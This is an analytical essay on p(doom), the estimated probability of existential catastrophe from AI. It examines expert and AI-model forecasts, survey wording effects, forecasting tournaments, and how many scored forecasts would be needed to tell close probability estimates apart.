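# How precise can estimates of existential risk from AI be, and how precise do decisions need them to be?

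## What does a probability of AI catastrophe claim?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. Many people who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause one, and some of them estimate the probability, informally called p(doom). Published estimates vary widely, and people dispute whether anyone has grounds to give one.

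That dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). GDN Online noted that he considered the risk from existing models low and did not explain how the extinction would happen.

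Critics objected to the number. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet most people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team will take it for an expert estimate. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that private probabilities help people compare and revise their beliefs, but objects to announcing a probability in public with no data or model behind it. In an interview reported by Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that a figure of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was "not grounded on science". The computer scientist Cal Newport doubted the danger itself. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This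 Is Not Okay*, he denied that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

Hinton's own position is harder to determine. In a CBS interview of March 2023, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he said only that the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent and was "not inconceivable". In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", which Harford (2026) quotes with approval in *The problem with P(doom)*. He also thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to a Chinese news report on the interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

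A person can have no method for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe and still have grounds for thinking some estimates are too low. Whether that position is defensible depends on what the probability means.

### A number for an expectation

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 0.1, or 10%, expects rain as strongly as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. This definition doesn't require a set of past cases, and two people who weigh the same information differently can hold different probabilities without either making a mistake in arithmetic. So Gold is right that Hubinger's figure comes from judgement, and Hubinger, who wrote "I personally think", would presumably agree, but they disagree about how much such a judgement is worth.

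The usual way to assess a forecaster's judgement is to check its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. A single forecast cannot show this, because a 10% chance of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry day. Forecasts of human extinction have the further problem that nobody would be alive to check them if it happened.

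Uncertainty differs from both randomness and ignorance. When a tossed coin has already landed under someone's hand, the outcome is no longer random, but onlookers are still uncertain which side is up. A person may say "50%" of a coin after a thousand tosses, or of a bent coin they have never seen tossed, but only in the second case would they struggle to defend that number against 40% or 60%. Hinton admitted to something close to this second kind of uncertainty when he remarked that nobody knows how to estimate the risk from AI.

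How people state a probability also matters. A point estimate is a single probability, such as 7%. A band is a range of probabilities that a decision maker treats as the same and names by a typical value. Someone who uses bands of 1%, 5% and 15% would put both 6% and 8% in the "5%" band. Hubinger's ">10%" is strictly a lower bound, as compatible with 11% as with 90%, although the headline on Maxwell's article gave it as a 10% chance. Hinton comes closer to choosing a band, since he rejects 1% but tolerates 10%.

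Precision is how finely someone states a number, and accuracy is how near the number is to the truth. A clock that shows the seconds but runs twenty minutes slow is precise but inaccurate. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. The four digits are no reason to think this figure is more accurate than a vaguer "very likely". Accuracy is also harder to define for an event that can happen only once. Humanity will either die out by 2036 or it won't, so in one sense the only correct probabilities are 0 and 1. People usually use "accurate probability" to mean something like the one a well-calibrated forecaster would give after considering all the available evidence, but no one has that figure to compare theirs with.

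Probabilities enter decisions through expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. A firm with a 10% chance of a $1 million repair bill and a 90% chance of no bill has an expected loss of $100,000. If the firm cares only about the average cost, it should pay at most $100,000 for a measure that rules out the damage.

### What a figure has to fix

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noticed that many expert predictions were too vague to hold the experts to account. According to Harford, he addressed this by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. A p(doom) likewise needs a specified event and date, as well as the conditions and amount of safety work it is based on.

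A probability of AI catastrophe can refer to different events. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In a single exchange in September, Hubinger wrote of killing all humans, while Samuel Marks, a colleague at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", in the text that Newport quotes. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts and the worst listed outcome is the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Roughly a billion deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but they would not by themselves be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might recover.

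The probability also depends on the deadline. The same project's forecasters put the chance of AI killing that many people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. In the September posts, Coxon wrote that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The phrases sound alike, but on the natural reading the first deadline is about four years after the posts and the second is ten.

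Conditions are easier to miss because speakers often leave them out. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, stated his. Axios quotes his warning that humans will permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. The first condition is that someone builds such a system. A person who thinks that will take a century can accept this warning and still give a tiny p(doom) for 2036.

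The words "without more robust alignment" state an assumption about safety effort. A probability of catastrophe may describe what would happen if developers continued with present methods, or it may be an overall forecast that already accounts for how people will respond to the danger, including to warnings about it. The same person can consistently give a high figure for the first and a low figure for the second. Reporters sometimes add an assumption about safety effort when the speaker hasn't stated one. Maxwell's article describes Hubinger's 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a qualification that does not appear in the post.

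Hinton's 10% to 20% has been reported with most of these variations. The Conversation gave it as the chance of extinction within three decades, and TechSpot as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, with no date. Fortune gave it as the chance of AI wiping out humans after superintelligence is developed. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* applied it to AI whose growth goes unchecked, and Scribner's report of the Huang interview made it the chance of societal collapse. Some of the variation may be Hinton's own, since he has been asked about this many times. Either way, a reader who sees only "10% to 20%" cannot tell which of these claims is meant.

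The same beliefs about AI can give very different probabilities of catastrophe, depending on the question asked. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that someone builds AI far beyond human ability by 2036, and a 90% chance by 2050. If someone does, they think there is a 20% chance that humans permanently lose control of it with present safety effort, and that a much larger effort would halve this. If humans lose control, they think there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. They expect any disaster to follow quickly, and they ignore every other route to one. With present safety effort, they therefore put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%.

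| Question | Anna's and Ben's answer |
|---|---|
| Do humans lose control, if someone builds such AI? | 20% |
| Do humans lose control by 2036? | 10% |
| Does everyone die by 2050? | 9% |
| Does everyone die by 2036? | 5% |
| Does everyone die by 2036, given the larger safety effort? | 2.5% |

An interviewer asks Anna and Ben for their p(doom). Anna has the first question in mind and says 20%, and Ben has the fourth in mind and says 5%. They don't disagree, but the audience hears a fourfold disagreement because the two figures answer different questions. Since the choice of question can change the figure this much, it is hardly worth arguing over whether the right figure is 6% or 8% until both sides have said which question they are answering.

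People can also report the same probability while disagreeing about how dangerous the AI would be. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds such AI by 2036, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if they do. David is certain that someone will build it and thinks there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Both report a p(doom) of 10%, so they might think they agree. But if they were on a committee deciding whether to train the system, the decision would depend on the chance that it kills everyone if it is built. Clara's estimate of that chance is five times David's, and neither of them reported it.

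### Decisions and alarms

AI developers and the governments that oversee them have to decide whether to train a new model, whether to release it, how long any delay should last, which safeguard to build with limited staff, and how much to budget for all of this. These are ordinary engineering decisions, in which a team trades cost and time against the chance of failure. They don't necessarily all need the same precision. A wide range of probabilities may lead to the same yes-or-no answer about release, but a budget can go up or down by any amount, so in principle any change in the probability could change it.

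Much of the public talk of p(doom) serves another purpose. Harford lists several uses for predictions, including small talk, attention, reputation and better decisions. Hinton seems to use his own figure to draw attention to the risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton, answering Huang in October 2026, said he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. A figure of 6% or 8% would serve that purpose equally well, since nobody would board at those odds either. The difference could matter, however, to a bus company deciding how much to spend on brakes.

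Confusion between the two uses probably accounts for some of the anger in September. Axios suggested that people inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The outsiders' interpretation is not unreasonable. If the number only means "we are worried and we don't know", then Gold has a point that people can give the warning without it. Some decisions don't need a probability either. In the same interview in which he dismissed Hinton's 10%, Huang said that AI laboratories that lack control should not ship their products.

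An accurate forecast can fail to help with a decision. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but neglected to think seriously about what form that computing power might take. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still of little use to a firm that needed to know whether its customers would want mainframes or laptops.

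We need to know both how precise an estimate of existential risk from AI can be and how precise an estimate we need for decisions about training, delay, safeguards and spending. If every decision would be the same at 6% as at 8%, being unable to tell the two apart does no harm. If some decision would change and the evidence cannot separate the two figures, whoever makes that decision needs a way of choosing that does not depend on knowing which figure is right.

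## How far apart are the estimates?

The forecasting project that Harford describes, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), is among the newest attempts to put numbers on catastrophic risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, launched it in September 2026. Every week, the institute asks four of the most capable AI models the same questions. Each model runs its own web searches, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute then publishes the median.

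The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports four AI models' estimates of the chance that a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause will kill at least a tenth of the world's population. On 10 September, the median estimate was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. (Harford gave the 2050 figure as below 5%, possibly from a later weekly run.) The models had the same question and the same web to search, but their answers for 2050 differed by a factor of five, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other two models must each have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%, because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two.

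In May and June 2026, the institute asked the human experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question. Their median estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI models' estimate for 2050 is three times as high. It is hard to say which group to trust more. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question.

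Some AI researchers give far higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He is "not claiming precision" and uses the figure to convey that several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved, so his 50% is like the one a person might give for a bent coin they have never seen tossed. The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic gave 50% by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Elon Musk has gone as high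 as 20%, according to Axios. An estimate as low as 0.3% is unlikely to make the news, so these figures are not a fair sample of what researchers think.

The table puts some of these figures beside the main surveys and tournaments, newest first. For groups it gives the median.

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | Nov 2026 | "Risk to humanity" (the newspaper's words) | 2030 | 50% |
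| Geoffrey Irving | Oct 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | None | About 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Four AI models | Sept 2026 | AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 6% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar, from AI | Varied with the wording | 5% or 10% |
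| Forecasters worried about AI | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasters sceptical of the danger | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.1% |
| AI experts in a tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions, and some from how researchers asked the questions. The rest is disagreement about what AI will do.

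### Different questions

The same LEAP panel answered several versions of the question within about three weeks, and its estimates differed widely between them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median was 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date. A journalist could truthfully report either number as the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster.

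The experts also answered under two assumptions about the speed of progress. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, their median estimate for the larger catastrophe by 2050 is 1%. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 5%. The medians for a catastrophe by 2030 differ by a larger factor, from 0.08% under slow progress to 1% under rapid progress.

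Surveys that look contradictory may also have asked about different events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. On average, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. LEAP's figure for 2030 is only 0.3%, but it refers to a tenth of humanity dying, whereas the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe. The MIT figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians.

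Even specialists sometimes confuse which event an estimate is about. The institute's post announcing AIRO contrasts its experts' low figures with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, an estimate it attributes to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei gave the figure to Axios, which quotes him as saying there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That could include extinction, but also many outcomes that people would survive.

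This kind of spread doesn't limit how precise an estimate can be, because stating the question fully removes it. But the estimates don't always end up closer together. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If everyone dies, so does a tenth of humanity, so, barring a very slow extinction, he should give the LEAP catastrophe by 2050 at least the same probability. The median LEAP expert gives it 2%. Hubinger's figure is at least five times as high, even though his event is worse and has an earlier deadline, so the two must disagree about the world by at least that much.

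### Different ways of asking

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers three times since 2016, most recently in 2023. Its surveys are the usual source for the claim that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. In the 2022 survey of 738 researchers, one group gave a median probability of 5% that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this will happen because humans fail to control advanced AI.

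The answers are inconsistent when taken together. An extinction that results from humans losing control of AI is also an extinction caused by AI, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Perhaps mentioning a failure of control made the danger easier to imagine. Another possible explanation is that people answer in round numbers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If more than half of respondents do so, the median is at least 10%. If slightly fewer than half do, and hardly anyone answers between 5% and 10%, the median drops to 5%, so a few people changing their answers can double the median.

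AI Impacts stresses in its *FAQ* how well its survey results agree. In 2023 it asked four different questions about the risk, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is good evidence that the typical respondent doesn't think the risk is one in a thousand. But because a change of wording can double the median, the survey can't show whether AI researchers collectively believe the risk is 6% or 8%.

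The respondents may also not represent the field well. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 took part, roughly one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk from AI. If many others declined for the same reason, the median is probably too high, but one refusal isn't enough to show that they did. Researchers who find the topic upsetting may also have declined, which could make the median too low. We can't tell from the survey alone which bias is larger.

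Smaller surveys show more plainly how the choice of respondents affects the estimate. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A month later, 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a median of 70% for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment if its development goes unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They answered just after hearing one of the book's authors argue for that conclusion. Neither survey measures the opinion of AI researchers in general.

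Survey questions that don't ask for a probability give a different impression of how worried researchers are. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Existential risk did not dominate their answers. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since one person could think there is a 5% chance of extinction, worry more from day to day about misinformation, and want development to slow down because of both.

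The largest effect of this kind comes from the format of the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked some members of the public for the probability of extinction as a percentage and others for odds ("1 in X"). The typical answer was roughly a million times lower in the odds format. People who answer in percentages may pick from the whole numbers between 1 and 99, so that someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely writes 1% or 2%, whereas odds make "1 in a million" as easy to write as "1 in 20". But the respondents who answered in odds also saw examples of very rare events, such as asteroid strikes, which may have drawn their answers down. Since the format and the examples changed together, we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

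It does show that the public's figures are very unreliable as measurements. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was around 15%. Respondents answered in percentages, and nobody knows how many of those who answered 1% meant something much smaller. Specialists and experienced forecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the format presumably affects them less. For them, the factor of two in the AI Impacts surveys may be a better guide to how much wording alone can change an answer.

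### Disagreement about the world

Differences in questions and formats don't seem to explain the whole spread. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which everyone answered the same carefully defined questions after hearing the same arguments. The participants included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, along with superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions. They read earlier estimates, worked in teams and debated one another, with prizes for good forecasts. The organisers hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to a shared answer, but according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, they didn't converge.

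The AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. But the experts differed more among themselves than the two medians did. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, and a quarter of the experts answered below 0.25%. Many AI experts would therefore have found the typical superforecaster's figure reasonable, and the 3% median describes very few of the experts' views. The two groups also differed on extinction from any cause by 2100, for which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters.

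Perhaps a tournament with dozens of questions left too little time for any one of them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, as described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median probability of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants, who were specialists, gave a median of 25%. The organisers asked both sides to explain their reasoning to each other, look for the sources of the disagreement, and find questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds about 2100.

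Hardly anyone changed their estimate much, and by the end the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants found some near-term questions that mattered to both sides, but they expected the answer to one of the best to close only about one of the twenty percentage points between them. The two groups were closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would seriously harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. So the sceptics did not think that powerful AI was impossible or harmless. Much of the dispute was about how soon such harm could come, and whether people would prevent it in the meantime.

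The LEAP experts had a similar disagreement in 2026 about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Their disagreement is partly about politics, so even a complete understanding of how AI systems work would not resolve it.

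Careful wording can't remove this part of the spread, and the evidence so far suggests that two months of argument can't either. It also limits how much coarse bands can help. Estimates from the middle half of the tournament's AI experts run from well below a "1%" band to nearly a "15%" band. Calling the risk "about 5%" takes a position in that dispute, even if it sounds noncommittal.

### Averages

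Averaging the estimates reduces forecasters' independent errors but not the errors they share. Independent errors partly cancel, so the scatter they cause in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters.

Suppose that someone who had considered all the evidence would put a risk at 8%. A hundred forecasters each estimate it. Their individual errors typically run to about 4 points either way, and they also share a bias of 2 points downward because they learned from the same mistaken source. Averaging divides the individual scatter by ten, to about 0.4 points, but leaves the shared bias, so the average will almost certainly be close to 6%. It will look precise enough to distinguish 6% from 8%, despite being about 2 points too low. Adding another thousand forecasters with the same bias would make people more confident in the average without correcting it.

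The choice of average also matters when the estimates are very far apart. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, roughly eight times their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.6%. Forecasting researchers have reasons for using each, but neither the sceptics nor the concerned group would accept either result.

Even if experts agreed with one another, they would still be uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) divided the variation in LEAP's forecasts, most of them about AI's progress and effects, into disagreement between experts and each expert's stated uncertainty about their own answer. Each accounted for roughly half.

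There is good evidence that forecasters share at least one error, which is underestimating how fast AI will progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public expected much less progress than occurred, and AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies tended to expect too much, and only slightly. This doesn't show that forecasts of catastrophe are too low, since someone can be wrong about the speed of AI and right about how well people will handle it. But the LEAP experts gave 5% by 2050 under rapid progress and 2% without that assumption. If they still underestimate the chance of rapid progress, then by their own reasoning 2% is too low, and surveying more people who make the same mistake would not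 correct it.

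## Can the estimates be tested or sharpened?

Adding more forecasters can't remove an error they all share. Checking forecasts against what happens might, and so might building up the probability from parts that people understand better. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither method gives governments a usable figure for extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. But a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can yet justify any particular probability.

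### Past cases, theory and track records

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. A motor insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, the reference class. The insurer has to decide whether "similar" means living in the same city, for example, or driving the same type of car, and Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that this choice might change the estimate by 20%. Insurers can work with that error, but it would turn 7% into 5.6% or 8.4%, so even an insurer with plenty of records could struggle to tell a 6% risk from an 8% one.

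People have proposed very different reference classes for extinction from AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that we can draw qualitative lessons from past cases, but nobody has found a way to turn those lessons into a percentage.

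A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one should happen. They use thousands of observed small impacts to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, then extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation works because the same physics governs small and large impacts. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by estimating how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids. The result also has no bearing on whether people could control such a machine.

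Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good track record can make up for the lack of past cases or a theory. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at one kind of question may not extend to a very different kind. Long-term forecasts also take too long to check. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, and in a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies this produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But once a tournament has published its medians, the easiest way to predict others' next answers is to start from them. The estimates could then converge without becoming more accurate.

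The fact that extinction from AI could happen only once doesn't by itself prevent anyone from giving it a probability. Every election is unique in its details too, and forecasters do well on elections. The writer Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him, but they argue that forecasts of extinction from AI have too little evidence behind them to guide policy.

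A staff member at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied that critics make forecasts too. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, they are comparing probabilities without stating them. Words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people, and numbers make it easier to see who disagrees and by how much, and to track how beliefs respond to news. The combined Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a technology optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

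Putting estimates in numbers lets people check them for consistency. The reply from Metaculus also contains an example, apparently by accident. It imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack that uses AI, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. Readers can find this mistake without waiting for an outcome, but they couldn't if the person had said "negligible". Consistency is a weak test, though, because a person who says 6% and a person who says 8% can each be internally consistent.

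### How many forecasts would a test need?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to support their doubts about track records. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. They argue that even if the first has the better record, we have no reason to prefer the 1% estimate, because a forecaster can do well on everyday questions while overestimating rare events by a factor of 10,000, and no scoring method would detect the error.

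Forecasting tournaments mostly use two scoring methods. The logarithmic (log) score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast of rain scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't, and scores nearer zero are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Under either method, forecasters can expect their best average score by stating the probability they really believe. The methods differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which later successes can offset, but an infinitely bad log score, which later successes can't offset.

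Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and states it. G does the same but never states a probability below a floor, e, of 1%. Such a floor is realistic because people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of a better average score than G?

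G's floor matters for only one question in a hundred, and even there it makes G's score only slightly worse. F's expected lead per question is of the order of e² by the log score and e³ by the Brier score. Luck gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1 per question, so its typical effect on an average of N scores is √(0.1/N). For this to be smaller than e², N has to be around 1/e⁴, or a hundred million. For it to be smaller than e³, as the Brier score requires, N has to be around 1/e⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

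But F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores may come from the questions. If they answered the same questions, they would give identical answers to ninety-nine in a hundred, and luck on those questions would not affect the difference between their scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate how much this helps, but it can be calculated directly. When an event's true probability p is below e, F's expected lead by the log score is p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)). For small probabilities this is close to e − p + p ln(p/e), and its average over all questions, including the ninety-nine in a hundred where the lead is zero, is e²/4. The lead also depends on luck. Usually the rare event doesn't happen and F gains a little, but occasionally it happens and G, who gave it the higher probability, gains much more. The variance of the lead is also about e²/4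 per question.

After N questions, F's expected total lead is therefore Ne²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × e/2. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations, which requires N = 4 × 1.645²/e², or about 11/e². With a floor of 1%, that is roughly 110,000 questions. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 8/e², or 80,000 questions.

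Most of those questions still don't help distinguish F from G, because F and G agree on them. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, the expected lead and its variance are both about e/4 per question, and N falls to about 11/e, or 1,100.

| What F and G answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
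| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all on events below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is only approximate because the result depends heavily on the few events that happen, probably five or six of the 1,100. Still, a test could include a thousand questions but not a trillion.

Telling 1% from one in a million is easier still. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If none did happen, that would be good evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

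Testing smaller probabilities takes far more questions. With a floor of one in a million, the test requires about 11 million questions on events rarer than that. In a 2013 passage quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock wrote that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament on probabilities from just below 1% down to one in ten billion, and that nobody would live long enough to finish it. They are surely right about the smallest of these probabilities, but they were too pessimistic about those just below 1%.

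The same method shows how many questions it would take to tell a 6% forecast from an 8% one. Suppose many unrelated events each have a true probability of 6%, and one forecaster always says 6% while another always says 8%. The first has a 95% chance of the better log score after about 1,700 questions, when roughly a hundred of the events have happened. So forecasters can in principle show that they are precise to two percentage points, if they have enough comparable events to forecast.

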